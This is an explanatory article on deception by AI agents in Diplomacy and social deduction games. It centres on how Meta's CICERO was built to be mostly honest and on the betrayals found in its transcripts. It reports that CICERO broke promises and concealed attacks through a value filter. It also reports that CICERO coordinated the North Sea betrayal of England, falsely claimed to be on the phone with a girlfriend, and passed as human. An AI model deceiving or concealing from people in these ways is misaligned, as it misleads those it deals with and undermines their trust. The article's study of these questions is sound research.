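# Multi-turn deception by AI agents in Diplomacy and social deduction games

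## The games and what counts as deception in them

In Diplomacy, Werewolf and Among Us, a player can win by getting other players to believe something false. Researchers have used these games to test AI agents. The best-known early case is Meta's CICERO, which played Diplomacy in ordinary English in 2022. Most agents since then have been large language models that write both their messages and their moves as prose.

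The questions behind these tests are whether an agent can keep up a false role over many turns, and whether a game would show it. Games have a large advantage as evidence because, when a match ends, the experimenter has every message and move and the true roles, and can compare what an agent told the others with what it then did. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) study Diplomacy partly because, although there is no settled way to measure deception or persuasion, the board limits the possible actions enough to make a start.

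### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each take one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The board has 34 supply centres, provinces that each sustain one army or fleet. A player who holds 18 of them after an autumn turn wins alone, but the surviving players can also agree to a draw. Russia starts with four centres and everyone else with three, which leaves 12 free. Once those are taken, a player can gain a centre only by taking it from another player.

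Each turn of Diplomacy covers half a year and starts with negotiation. The rulebook from the game's publisher, Renegade Game Studios (2023), gives players 30 minutes to talk on the first turn and 15 on each later one. They can meet privately in twos and threes, say anything they like and even sign agreements, but nothing they say or sign is binding. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Researchers call this version full-press Diplomacy. The no-press version has the same orders but no messages.

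Negotiation matters in Diplomacy because of the support rule. Every unit has a strength of one, a province holds only one unit, and equal forces block each other, so a lone army cannot push out another lone army. A second unit has to give up its own move to add its strength to the attack. For example, if a French army in Gascony supports another French army moving from Marseilles to Burgundy, the attack has a strength of two and drives out a single German defender. The supporting unit may belong to another player, and a power with three units will soon want that help. The other player can promise support, but the power that asked for it cannot see the actual order until it is too late to respond.

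Diplomacy allows players to lie, but Renegade Game Studios warns in its short rules for beginners that people who lie consistently end up without willing allies. Human players seem to know this and lie rarely. In twelve games that Peskov and colleagues published in 2020, the players marked whether each message they sent contained a lie. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, count 842 lies among the 17,289 messages, just under 5%, and class 286 of those as deceptive talk about moves. The figure covers only what the senders were willing to call a lie. Still, it suggests that players who deceive others in Diplomacy mostly deal honestly and send a false message at a well-chosen moment.

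### Hidden-role games

In a hidden-role game, also called a social deduction game, some players have to deceive from the start. The model for the genre is Mafia, which Dimitry Davidoff created in 1986. Werewolf is the same game with a different story. *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)* (Brand, 2026) describes a typical version. The players draw secret roles. A few are mafiosi, who know one another, and the rest are villagers, who know only their own roles. Each day, the remaining players debate, vote one player out, and then learn whether that player was Mafia. Each night, the mafiosi secretly remove a player. A detective, if there is one, may then privately check one player's allegiance. The villagers win when no mafiosi are left, and the Mafia wins when the villagers are no longer a majority.

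Werewolf, Among Us and Blood on the Clocktower share this structure but differ in their roles and rules. In each, an informed minority acts in secret and then has to talk and vote alongside the uninformed majority it is working against. The nine-player Werewolf game in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) has three werewolves, three plain villagers, and a seer, a witch and a hunter with special powers. In Among Us, the majority are crewmates who do tasks around a map, and the minority are impostors who can kill a crewmate in the same room. When someone reports a body, the players hold a meeting.

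Brand proves what the best play is in one small case, with one mafioso, one detective and players who can use cryptography to send anonymous and signed messages. The mafioso should follow the villagers' procedure exactly during the day and choose a victim at random at night. A mafioso who poses as the detective is certain to lose if there are five or more players. The best deception therefore consists of one false claim, to be a villager, and then acting only as a villager would. Ordinary games leave far more room for argument, but the result is a reason not to measure deception by counting false statements.

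### Kinds of deception

Deception, broadly, means causing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some other goal. A Diplomacy position from Wongkamjan and colleagues helps to distinguish its forms. England has a fleet in Norway, and Germany has one next to it in the Skagerrak, the strait to the south. England suggests that Germany move into Sweden, from where it could take St Petersburg from Russia, and offers to support the move. Germany could accept or attack England in Norway instead. To extend their example, suppose Russia has privately offered to support a German attack on Norway.

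| Kind | What Germany does | What an observer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Lie: a statement the speaker represents as true while holding it to be false | Tells England that Russia has not been in touch | What Germany knew |
| Equivocation: vague speech that misleads without stating a falsehood | Replies that Sweden "could suit us both" and leaves it there | How England would naturally read the reply |
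| Concealment: holding back a relevant fact | Discusses Sweden at length and never mentions Russia's offer | What Germany knew, and that it mattered to England |
| Broken commitment: an action a player said it would take and then did not take | Agrees to go to Sweden and sends the fleet elsewhere | The message and the order |
| Premeditated deception: a promise made when the plan to break it already exists | Accepts Russia's offer, then promises England to go to Sweden | Germany's plan at the time of the promise |

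A promise that a player never intends to keep is a lie, and it becomes a broken commitment when the orders are revealed. But a program that has only the messages and orders can find only the broken commitments. Wongkamjan and colleagues count one whenever a player's final orders omit an action the player agreed to, whatever the motive. For example, Germany may have agreed in good faith, then noticed a French threat to Denmark and sent the fleet there without telling England. The researchers class even this as deception because England went on acting on a false belief, though one could just as well call it an impolite change of mind. They accept that some broken commitments are honest mistakes, such as a mistyped order, though a player who claims to have mistyped may be lying. The count also misses lies that break no promise, such as a false story about what Russia said last night.

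The traditional definition of a lie is stricter than everyday use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives it as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. Silence and misleading truths are therefore not lies. In the entry's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She truthfully answers that he has been ill for two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with him the night before. Taken literally, the definition would also mean that most of the AI players in these experiments do not lie, because the speaker must believe the listener is a person, and most of the matches are between programs. The looser wording in the table avoids that result.

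Equivocation is probably the hardest kind of deception to identify. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, divide the deceptive talk of Among Us players into falsification, concealment and equivocation. Their example of falsification is a killer who claims to have been in the medical bay "the whole time", and their example of equivocation is a player who says they were near the storage room earlier but "didn't really see what happened". An honest but confused crewmate could say the same thing as the second player. Milkowski and Weninger also acknowledge that language models' training rewards plausible and cautious replies, so a model may hedge out of habit in any role.

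### Deception by a machine

Whether a program playing Diplomacy can know or plan anything is contested. *AI Deception* (Park et al., 2023) tries to avoid the question by defining deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others" to promote some end other than telling the truth. Under this definition, the system need not literally have beliefs or goals. It must show a regular pattern of behaviour that people would call deceptive in a human and that serves whatever its training or task rewards.

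Under this definition, an agent can deceive without saying anything false. Park and colleagues cite a text game called Hoodwinked, in which AI agents playing the killer said how sad it was that their victim had died. None of these remarks is a lie on its own, but across many games they made players who had not seen the murder less likely to identify the killer.

The definition leaves open whether AI systems have beliefs and goals. Park and colleagues think there are decent arguments that current systems do, at least if a mental state is whatever plays the right role in producing behaviour. They also consider the views that language models only act out characters and that they predict words without understanding them, and argue that the danger is much the same on all three. That seems right, but it doesn't help us decide whether a single message is deceptive. A model that tells England something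 false about the board may be deceiving England or may have misread the map, and we could distinguish the two only by looking for a pattern. The definition is also wide enough to include chatbots that flatter their users or repeat popular misconceptions, which is quite different from secretly planning an attack on Norway.

Premeditation is the hardest element to establish because it depends on when the agent formed its plan. Experimenters usually look for evidence in private reasoning, the text an agent writes before acting, which the other players cannot see. If Germany writes in its notes that it will attack Norway, then promises in its next message to move to Sweden, the evidence of premeditation is fairly strong. It is not conclusive because, as Park and colleagues point out, models' explanations of their own answers can be false rationalisations.

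### One lie and a sustained role

A lie about orders has to last only until the orders are revealed. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan et al.) gives the example of a game in which Italy told France, in a single message, that the Italian army in Tyrolia would move to Munich that turn. France believed it and lost first Burgundy and then Marseilles to Germany.

A player who takes on a false role has to maintain it over many turns. If Germany has attacked Norway and still wants England's trust, its next message must explain the attack in a way that fits everything it wrote before. Meanwhile, Germany has told Russia that it was on Russia's side all along, and has perhaps told France that the attack was a misunderstanding. Any two of these players can compare what Germany told them, and each new move could also contradict its story.

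In hidden-role games, most of the talk is public, so a werewolf usually tells everyone the same story, but the evidence against that story builds up. In the Mafia games in *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies* (Huang and Xiao, 2026), all players learn each morning who voted for whom and which side the eliminated player was on. A mafioso who kept voting to spare a partner looks harmless until the partner's side is revealed, and must then explain those votes.

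Contradictions are worth looking for, but their absence proves less. Park and colleagues note that a deception can be perfectly consistent, and that training a system against consistency checks might only teach it to lie more consistently.

### What a score measures

Many experiments report results as Elo ratings, a system that began in chess. Each player has a number, and the gap between two numbers predicts how often one beats the other. If A and B are the two ratings, the expected score of the player rated A is

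1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives about 0.64, a lead of 200 about 0.76 and a lead of 400 about 0.91. After each game the rating moves by K × (actual score − expected score), K being a constant that sets how fast ratings change. With K at 32, a player rated 1500 who beats one rated 1700 gains about 24 points. Only gaps carry meaning, and only among players who have met the same opposition, so 1600 in one experiment cannot be set against 1600 in another. In a hidden-role game an experimenter can fit one rating to a model's games as a killer and a separate one to its games as a villager.

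A rating based on wins doesn't measure deception directly, because the hidden side can win without deceiving anyone. Huang and Xiao give the odds for a Mafia game in which every daytime vote falls on a random player. With 16 players, 3 of them mafiosi, the Mafia wins 57.6% of the time, and with 100 players and 7 mafiosi it wins 53.0%. A model that wins 58% of its games as a mafioso in the smaller setting has therefore done about as well as it would if the votes were random. To show that an agent sustained a deceptive role, an experiment needs to compare its win rate with that baseline or examine what it told other players from turn to turn.

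A result can measure capability, which is what a system can do when given a role, or propensity, which is what it tends to do without one. If a model is told that it is a werewolf and that werewolves win by staying hidden, its lies are some evidence of capability rather than propensity, because it is following instructions. A poor result is weaker evidence, because the fault may lie in the harness, the software that describes the game to the model, stores its notes and turns its replies into moves.

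Diplomacy falls somewhere between the two. It assigns no player a deceptive role, and a player can do well by keeping its word, but the rules permit lying and a well-timed betrayal can win the game. A model that breaks promises without being instructed to has shown a tendency to do so when betrayal can help it win and all players know that promises aren't binding. This doesn't establish whether it would also break promises to the people who oversee it.

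## How CICERO was built to be honest in Diplomacy

CICERO, which Meta announced in November 2022, was the first AI agent to reach human level in full-press Diplomacy. Its designers wanted it to tell other players the truth about its moves most of the time. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how they did this, and *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives the settings. Together they give enough detail to infer which kinds of deception the system discouraged and which it still allowed.

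The researchers built CICERO to be honest largely so that it would win. According to Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world*, early versions deceived more openly and played poorly, so the researchers added filters to make the bot lie less. Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion who worked on CICERO, similarly says in Vice's *Meta’s Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that the language model had to overcome the large amount of lying in its training data before it could play well. Neither article gives figures for the early versions.

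CICERO consists of a planner, which chooses moves, and a language model, which writes messages using those moves as part of its input. Bakhtin and colleagues call these moves the intent of a message, by which they mean a list of orders for the sender and the recipient, not a mental state. Suppose CICERO is playing Germany in the position described earlier, and the planner has chosen to move the German fleet to Sweden with English support. The language model might then ask England for that support. The message is honest only if the planner has really chosen that move, and it stays true only if the planner doesn't change the move before orders are submitted.

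### Training a model to describe a plan

The training data came from 125,261 games played on webDiplomacy.net, an online Diplomacy site. Of these, 40,408 included dialogue, with about 12.9 million messages in total. The team took a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, pretrained on internet text, and trained it further to predict each message from the board, the recent orders, the sender's conversations so far and the sender's skill rating. In play, they set the rating to the top band so that the model would imitate better players.

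A model trained only in this way writes what a human might write in the same position, including lies. The team therefore wanted to label every message in the training data with an intent, but the data contained only messages and orders. They could not use the orders as labels. If a human playing Germany promised to move to Sweden and then attacked Norway, the data would pair a friendly message with an attack, and the model could learn to write friendly messages when it was planning attacks.

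The team trained a separate model to predict a player's moves from the conversation, using only turns in which the player seemed to have been truthful. To filter out the other turns, they scored each turn by the estimated chance that someone would open the next one with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", then removed the 5% with the highest scores. This test is rough, because a lie that the victim never noticed would probably get a low score, and so would a failure to mention something.

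The resulting model then labelled every message in the games with dialogue. For each message, its input was the conversation up to that point, followed by two invented lines in which both players said they had entered their orders, to signal that they had reached an agreement. On 194 messages that the team labelled by hand, the predicted moves included the right orders 97% of the time, compared with 93% for the version without the restriction to truthful turns and 77% for a basic version.

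The language model's training data still included human lies, but they were labeled as if sincere. If a person playing Germany had falsely promised to move to Sweden, the label would usually be a move to Sweden. The model therefore learned to write about moving to Sweden when its input contained a plan to go there, regardless of what the human player then did.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested the result in 126 situations from human games. Two expert players judged whether each message fitted the plan the model had received. With intents, 117 of 126 messages (92.9%) did. The figure was 83.3% for a model that saw the board but no intents, and 76.2% for one that saw only the conversation. The experts were members of the team, but they did not know which model had written which message. These figures describe messages before any filtering. They measure whether messages agreed with the plan at the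 time of writing, not whether CICERO later carried it out.

### How the planner predicted other players

The planner had to predict what people would do after talking to each other. A model that only imitates human games is not enough, because it is easy to fool. In one test position, an imitation model playing England put a 94% probability on moving an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had not agreed to this, and the model put an 85% probability on Belgium. Brown and colleagues suggest that, in human games, players send such thanks almost only when there has been an agreement, so the model treated the thanks as a reason to move there.

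Learning purely by playing against copies of itself has the opposite problem. An agent can become very strong against its copies and still play in ways that human allies find incompatible with their own habits. CICERO's planner combined the two approaches with an algorithm called piKL. It assumes that each player i wants a high score but also tends to act as a human would, and so maximises

U_i = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

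Here π_i is the player's policy, meaning the probability of each possible set of orders, and π_−i stands for the policies of everyone else. The term u_i is the player's expected final score. The policy τ_i is the imitation model's prediction, given the board and the conversation. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the player's policy departs from that prediction, and λ sets how much departures cost. In the solution, the probability of an action is proportional to

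τ_i(a) × exp(Q_i(a) / λ)

where Q_i(a) is the action's expected score against the other players' predicted policies.

Suppose the imitation model gives England a 90% chance of keeping a promise and a 10% chance of breaking it, and breaking it would add 0.02 to England's expected score. If λ is 0.3, the predicted chance that England breaks the promise rises only to 11%. If λ is 0.01, it rises to 45%, and if λ is 0.001, England is almost certain to break it. CICERO could not know how opportunistic each player was, so the algorithm drew λ repeatedly from six values between 0.001 and 0.3. It also scaled these values to the uncertainty of the position.

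CICERO's planner gave less weight to a promise that went against the interests of the player who made it, so CICERO needed no separate lie detector for other players' messages. The planner ran this calculation separately for each of the other six players, because a player such as France cannot react to a private conversation between Germany and England.

The expected scores came from a value model, a neural network that estimates each player's final score from a position. The team trained it through self-play while keeping its play close to that of humans. Its input included the board and recent orders but no messages, because simulating conversations during self-play would have taken an extremely large amount of computation.

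### What the messages were based on

For the current turn, the planner gave the language model the orders that CICERO was then planning to play. This was the core of the honesty design, and Bakhtin and colleagues write that it "maximizes Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate". If the system worked as intended, CICERO would not tell England that it was going to Sweden while planning to attack Norway.

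For the recipient's half of the intent, the planner first shortlisted moves that the recipient might plausibly make and that a human in CICERO's position might plausibly propose. It then chose the one with the highest expected score for CICERO, without considering the recipient's score. The proposals still often suited both sides, because the planner's predictions gave more weight to moves that benefited the recipient.

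Another model chose the moves for later turns by imitating the intents behind human messages. Brown and colleagues explain that planning these moves properly would have taken too long and mattered less because the future board was so uncertain. The intent also included no moves beyond the next movement turn. CICERO could therefore make a promise about the following year that the planner had never evaluated.

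Meta AI's *AI at Meta presents Cicero* includes a game in which CICERO, playing Austria, encouraged Italy on the second turn to attack Turkey. Italy agreed but said it would need help in 1902, and CICERO replied, "Of course, happy to do that!" A human who wrote this might have had a plan to help or might just have been polite. CICERO's reply was based at most on a prediction of what a human in Austria's place would have in mind. The reply did not hide an existing plan to attack Italy, but the planner had not decided to help Italy either.

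### The message filters

The language model often wrote messages that were confused or did not match its intent, so several filters checked each message before CICERO sent it.

The largest filter combined 16 classifiers to catch nonsense. The team trained them to distinguish real human messages from faulty ones, some of which it made by changing details, such as replacing "Paris" with "Picardy". The classifiers rejected about 53% of the candidate messages in the league games, but they could still miss contradictions. In a test game, CICERO asked Italy to move an army to Venice and later objected to the move, and Italy complained that it had been CICERO's idea.

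Another filter checked the message against CICERO's planned move for the current turn. A model predicted CICERO's move from the conversation, first without the message and then with it. If adding the message made the model rate the planned move as noticeably less likely, the system discarded the message. For example, if CICERO planned to attack Norway but drafted a message telling England it wanted peace in the north, the prediction would probably shift away from an attack. Because the filter measured how a message changed the predicted move, it could also catch some messages that were literally true but misleading.

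The team set this filter's threshold using 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of CICERO had played against people. Experts had marked 20 of the messages as contradicting the intent behind them. The filter caught 13 of those 20 (65%) and wrongly rejected 24% of the other messages. With only 20 cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The filter may also have done worse on new messages, because the team chose the threshold using these same ones. If the rates in this sample held for the league, roughly one of the 130 or so messages CICERO sent in each game would have contradicted its plan when CICERO wrote it.

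The last main filter was meant to remove messages that would hurt CICERO's score, and had little to do with honesty. Because the language model was given CICERO's real plan, it might reveal an attack to the victim. Brown and colleagues compare this to announcing in Rock-Paper-Scissors that one is about to play Rock. The system therefore generated eight candidate messages, estimated how the recipient would respond to each, and calculated CICERO's expected score if it went ahead with its plan. When the best and worst candidates' expected scores differed by at least 0.007, or by a factor of at least 1.1, the system dropped the three worst candidates and picked at random from the rest. The team set these thresholds so that the filter would act about 15% of the time.

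This filter would tend to remove a message that warned England about an attack on Norway, because England would then defend and CICERO's expected score would fall. The design therefore allowed CICERO to conceal its plans. The filter also did not check whether messages were true, so if a false reassurance got past the other checks, it would score well because it would leave England unprepared.

The developers said publicly that CICERO withheld information. Noam Brown told Popular Science that the bot "will strategically leave out information" in some situations, such as when it is planning to attack someone. Goff, however, told Vice that as CICERO became more truthful, it was more likely to reveal an attack to the victim, and that it performed better even when it did so. He added that it learned not to volunteer information but would usually answer a specific question honestly. The word "usually"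 is important because the value filter applied to CICERO's answers as well as to messages it initiated.

### Changes of plan

CICERO updated its intents whenever it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the most recent plan. A message that was honest when CICERO sent it could therefore be false a minute later.

Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which CICERO's move depended on a single reply. CICERO, playing France, had proposed to England that they stop fighting. When England agreed to leave the English Channel if CICERO's fleet went back to the North Atlantic, the planner predicted with 85% probability that the English fleet would withdraw, and it moved CICERO's fleet back as agreed. When England instead replied that it couldn't trust CICERO, the planner put the chance of an English attack at about 90% and sent the fleet to attack Edinburgh. Changing plans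 in response to a reply is reasonable play, but a message from a third player could also change CICERO's plan, and the player who had received the earlier promise would not know.

CICERO also had no mechanism for withdrawing a promise. A separate model, with some added rules, decided when CICERO wrote and to whom. Brown and colleagues say that this model used the board and the conversation as input, but not CICERO's intents. Suppose CICERO told England that it was going to Sweden, and then a message from Russia led the planner to choose Norway. The change of plan would not in itself prompt another message to England. If CICERO wrote to England again, the message would be based on the new plan, but the value filter might remove any version that revealed the attack.

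The league games made this worse because players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn. To keep up, the team ran each conversation on its own machine and used another to update CICERO's orders. Only a new message from the recipient interrupted the writing of a reply, and the system sometimes reused a stored intent for several messages. A message to England could therefore be slightly out of date if Russia had just written. The models' input also typically covered only a few turns of dialogue, according to a team member posting as MetaAI_Official in a Reddit question session, so older promises dropped out of it.

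### How much a promise weighed

CICERO chose its final orders by maximising

u(a) + λ log τ(a)

Here u(a) is CICERO's expected final score if it plays orders a and the other players move as it predicts, and τ(a) is the probability that the imitation model assigns to those orders given the conversation. The team set λ to 0.003. If a human who had written CICERO's messages would probably go to Sweden, τ is higher for Sweden, which makes CICERO somewhat more likely to keep its word.

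To see how much more likely, suppose that CICERO has promised to go to Sweden and has only two options. The imitation model gives a 90% chance that it will keep the promise and a 10% chance that it will break it. CICERO breaks the promise if

u(break) − u(keep) > 0.003 × (ln 0.9 − ln 0.1) = 0.003 × ln 9 ≈ 0.0066

On this scale, the highest possible score in a game is 1 and the average is 1/7, or about 0.143. A gain of 0.0066 is about two-thirds of a percentage point.

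That threshold is small compared with the value of a supply centre. The league games stopped at the end of 1908, and if nobody had won outright, each player's score was proportional to the square of the number of centres it held. If five players finished with 10, 8, 6, 5 and 5 centres, the leader would score 0.40. Taking one more centre from the player in second place would raise this to about 0.47. That gain is eleven times the threshold, so even a one-in-ten chance of it would outweigh the promise.

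A firmer promise raises the threshold only slightly, because the logarithm grows slowly. Even if the imitation model assigned a 99% probability to CICERO keeping its word, the threshold would be only about 0.014. Brown and colleagues accurately write that this term made CICERO prefer consistency with its dialogue "if multiple actions had similar predicted values".

The term is also only loosely an honesty bonus, because the imitation model predicts what people do after such a conversation, and people sometimes break their promises. In a position where most human players would betray an ally, τ would favour betrayal. The term also constrained CICERO's own moves more loosely than the moves it predicted for other players. The λ of 0.003 is near the bottom of the range that the planner used for those predictions, and Bakhtin and colleagues say they chose a smaller value to give CICERO more leeway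 to depart from what a human would do.

The expected score did not fully make up for this. Players who break promises lose allies, but the value model's input did not include messages. The model could learn that attacks tend to provoke retaliation, because its input included recent orders and its training stayed close to human play. But it could not distinguish attacks that broke a promise from those that did not. It gave a German fleet in Norway the same value whether Germany had promised to stay away or had announced the attack in advance. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions and did not model how dialogue might affect relationships over the game.

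The design therefore made CICERO unlikely to plan deception about the current turn, but allowed it to break commitments whenever it found a better move. Published transcripts and later human trials show that it broke commitments.

### The 2022 league

CICERO played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy between 19 August and 13 October 2022. It faced 82 people and sent 5,277 messages. Its mean score was 25.8%. The seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so the other six players averaged 12.4%.

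Bakhtin and colleagues report that CICERO ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. It was fourth of 46 in that group, according to the full list of scores in the supplement. Among all 83 competitors it was tenth, but six of the nine people above it had played only one game, so luck may have affected their scores a lot. CICERO ranked second among the 19 who had played at least five games, and it won an eight-game tournament within the league.

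CICERO was a strong player at this speed, but the league does not show that honesty was the reason. To show that, the team would have needed to enter a version without intents, or one that lied more, against similar opponents. They did not test a version without intents on people. According to MetaAI_Official, that version's messages would probably have frustrated the other players and quickly revealed that it was an AI.

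Brown and colleagues compared CICERO with a version without intents or filters in games against other programs. Against six agents that imitated human play, CICERO scored 32.0% and the other version scored 35.5%. Removing the filters let the agent send more messages, and the imitation agents responded to the number of friendly messages rather than their content, so the higher score is not evidence that honesty hurts. Against six copies of CICERO, the version without intents scored 14.5%, almost exactly an equal share among seven players. The team concluded that games against imitation agents may not be a reliable test of changes to dialogue. Wongkamjan and colleagues later removed some of CICERO's ability to communicate and found that it still won as often.

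The evidence that honesty helped CICERO win comes mostly from its developers' experience with earlier versions. Their account is plausible, since good human players also say they lose allies when they lie. However, CICERO could not calculate that loss for itself, and it's hard to say how much of its success came from honest messages rather than good tactics.

### Meta's claims about honesty

At the end of their paper, Bakhtin and colleagues write that dishonesty is common in Diplomacy, but that they reached human-level performance by controlling CICERO's dialogue "to be largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They add that CICERO occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. They also describe a filter that reduced the risk of CICERO revealing its plans to an enemy. In context, "largely honest" refers to how the planner controlled the messages, and the paper gives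 no figure for how often CICERO kept its promises.

Some public statements were stronger. The developer Mike Lewis wrote on Twitter that CICERO was "designed to never intentionally backstab", though Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* also quotes his qualification that "sometimes it changes its mind". In the Reddit session, MetaAI_Official said that CICERO did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents, and Goff said that it only ever "lied" by accident, when it changed its plan after sending a message. Press coverage sometimes dropped the qualifications. The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* said that CICERO does not go back on its deals and "always plays straight".

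Lewis and Goff were right that CICERO normally had no plan to betray a player when it made a promise about the current turn. But "never intentionally" is too strong, because CICERO's final rule could choose a betrayal for a gain of less than one percentage point. When CICERO moved against an ally, its planner selected that move for its higher expected score, so the move was as intentional as any other, even if the earlier promise was sincere.

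The honesty measures also covered only talk about the game. During the league games, nobody told CICERO's opponents that one of the players was an AI. The website did tell its users that it took part in AI research and that some types of game included AI agents. Brown and colleagues write that they didn't disclose more because they wanted to see whether CICERO could pass as human, and because they expected players who knew about it to treat it differently. In earlier experiments without messages, some players had tried to identify the AI so they could attack it.

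No message during the games suggested that a player had recognised CICERO as an AI, although one player mentioned a suspicion in the chat after a game. After the experiments, the team told all participants that they had played against an AI and asked for consent to publish their conversations with it.

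## CICERO's betrayals and how often it broke its word

Meta published the transcripts of CICERO's league games, so other researchers could check its claims about honesty. Peter Park, a postdoctoral fellow at MIT, had doubts as soon as he read the paper. In *AI already ‘skilled’ at deception; should we be worried?*, Aron quotes him describing the claim that CICERO was "largely honest and helpful" as "suspiciously rosy and overconfident". His reason was that well-timed betrayals are an advantage in Diplomacy and CICERO had played very well. Park and four co-authors searched the transcripts for deception and reported their findings in *AI Deception*, a 2023 preprint that the journal *Patterns* published in May 2024.

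Live Science's *'Master of deception'* quotes a statement in which Park concluded that CICERO had become a "master of deception". In the same year, Wongkamjan and colleagues reported on 24 new games between CICERO and people, but concluded that CICERO had difficulty with deception and persuasion. These findings conflict less than they seem, because Park's team collected cases while Wongkamjan's team counted messages.

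### The cases in the transcripts

In the best-known case, CICERO played France while people played Germany and England, according to The Conversation's *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*. The messages concerned the North Sea, which England held. It contains no supply centre but borders six, including London and Edinburgh, so losing it would have left England exposed.

CICERO proposed to Germany that one of them invade the North Sea, and Germany agreed to do it. CICERO then offered England an alliance and promised to "support the North Sea", which in Diplomacy means adding a unit's strength to the defence. After England accepted, CICERO told Germany, "Move to the North Sea, England thinks I'm supporting him." The wording comes from Park and O'Gara's own summary of *AI Deception*.

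In a post on the forum LessWrong, Park, Goldstein and colleagues describe these as selected messages from game 438141. CICERO won that game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up, and they say its repeated deception helped. The deception may have helped, but CICERO's tactics were also very strong, and we can't tell from one victory how much the messages contributed.

CICERO was also playing France when it agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, an area that both players promise to keep their units out of. Soon afterwards, it suggested to Germany that the two of them attack England. *AI Deception* presents this as a betrayal rather than premeditated deception, because the friendly agreement came before the hostile proposal.

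In another case, CICERO was playing Austria and broke a non-aggression agreement by attacking Russia, which was played by a human. Russia asked why, and added that Austria was now obviously a threat to everyone. CICERO's answer began "To be honest" and said it had expected Russia to take some guaranteed gains in Turkey and then attack Austria.

The language model that wrote that answer had no record of the planner's earlier calculations, so it wrote what a human player might say after a betrayal. The answer reads like an account of CICERO's reasoning, and the planner may well have predicted a Russian attack, but its reasons for attacking may have been different.

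In the last case, CICERO's infrastructure failed for ten minutes during a game. When the bot returned, a human player asked where it had been, and CICERO replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. *AI Deception* calls this a bald-faced lie and suggests it may have helped CICERO by making the other player trust it as a fellow human.

The girlfriend message was false and could have misled the person who read it. But it may not have been a lie, because nothing in CICERO kept track of whether it had a girlfriend. The language model had learned to write from human players, some of whom have girlfriends and talk on the phone. CICERO's honesty measures covered only talk about moves, so they did not apply to this message.

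### The defence that CICERO changed its mind

In 2022, Mike Lewis, one of CICERO's developers, explained its betrayals by saying that "sometimes it changes its mind", as Rock Paper Shotgun quotes him. MetaAI_Official gave the same explanation on Reddit.

Meta's public reply to the criticism was much narrower. After Park's statement about a "master of deception" appeared in the New York Post's *Meta’s AI system ‘Cicero’ learning how to lie, deceive humans*, Meta told the newspaper that the models its researchers had built "are trained solely to play the game Diplomacy". That reply concerns where CICERO's behaviour might matter, but it doesn't explain the messages about the North Sea.

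Lewis's explanation fits the demilitarised zone and the attack on Russia fairly well. In each case CICERO made an agreement, and later its planner found a better move. The North Sea case is harder to explain this way. Park and colleagues argue that CICERO cannot have changed its mind, because it had already planned with Germany to betray England when it offered England an alliance.

The order of the messages rules out the simplest explanation, that CICERO made England a sincere promise and only later thought of attacking. However, CICERO's planner recomputed its intents after every message, so CICERO was not carrying out a stored plan. At least three explanations are compatible with this design.

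**The plan may have changed twice.** The planner may have dropped the support for England, restored it while CICERO was writing to England, and dropped it again before CICERO wrote back to Germany. Each message would then have matched the plan at the time. This is somewhat plausible because Germany was going to do the invading, and France's part could have been as small as withholding one support order. The planner may have estimated that giving that support was worth about as much as using the unit elsewhere. England's acceptance could also have caused the last change, if the planner predicted that a reassured England would leave the North Sea poorly defended and a German attack would be more likely to succeed.

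**The message contradicted the plan.** CICERO's plan may never have included supporting England. The language model could have written the promise anyway, and the filter meant to catch such contradictions could have missed it. By the earlier rough estimate, this happened about once per game, which would mean around 40 times in the league.

*AI Deception* describes the promise as a commitment to defend England if anyone invaded. CICERO had no plan that matched this promise, because an intent was a fixed list of orders and could not express a condition. If the promise was about later turns, the planner had never evaluated it.

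CICERO could therefore have produced the whole sequence, including the final message to Germany, without a standing plan to betray England. That message sounds like the last step of a scheme because it refers to England's mistaken belief. But the language model's input included CICERO's conversations with all six other players, so it had access to the promise to England when it generated the message. It had also been trained on many games in which human players discussed their victims with their allies.

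A contradictory message seems somewhat more likely than two changes of plan. It requires only one failure, of a kind the developers had measured, whereas the other explanation requires the planner to have switched to a friendly plan just when CICERO wrote to England. If the promise did contradict the plan, CICERO promised support when it already planned to do something else, which is premeditated deception in the sense used here. Park's team may well be right on this point.

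CICERO's planner chose orders for units and could not represent a fake alliance as a step towards an attack. This makes it harder to accept the stronger claim in *AI Deception* that CICERO was "planning in advance to build a fake alliance" in order to leave a player undefended. The value filter came closest to such planning, since it could favour a reassuring message over a revealing one, but it only compared candidates for the next message.

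The best case against CICERO is that England falsely believed support was coming, and CICERO encouraged Germany to take advantage of that belief. This holds whatever the planner was doing. If the plan did change, nothing in the system required CICERO to tell England, which left a gap in the honesty rule. A player who makes a sincere promise, then changes its mind and says nothing, has not lied, but it would still be unwise to trust that player.

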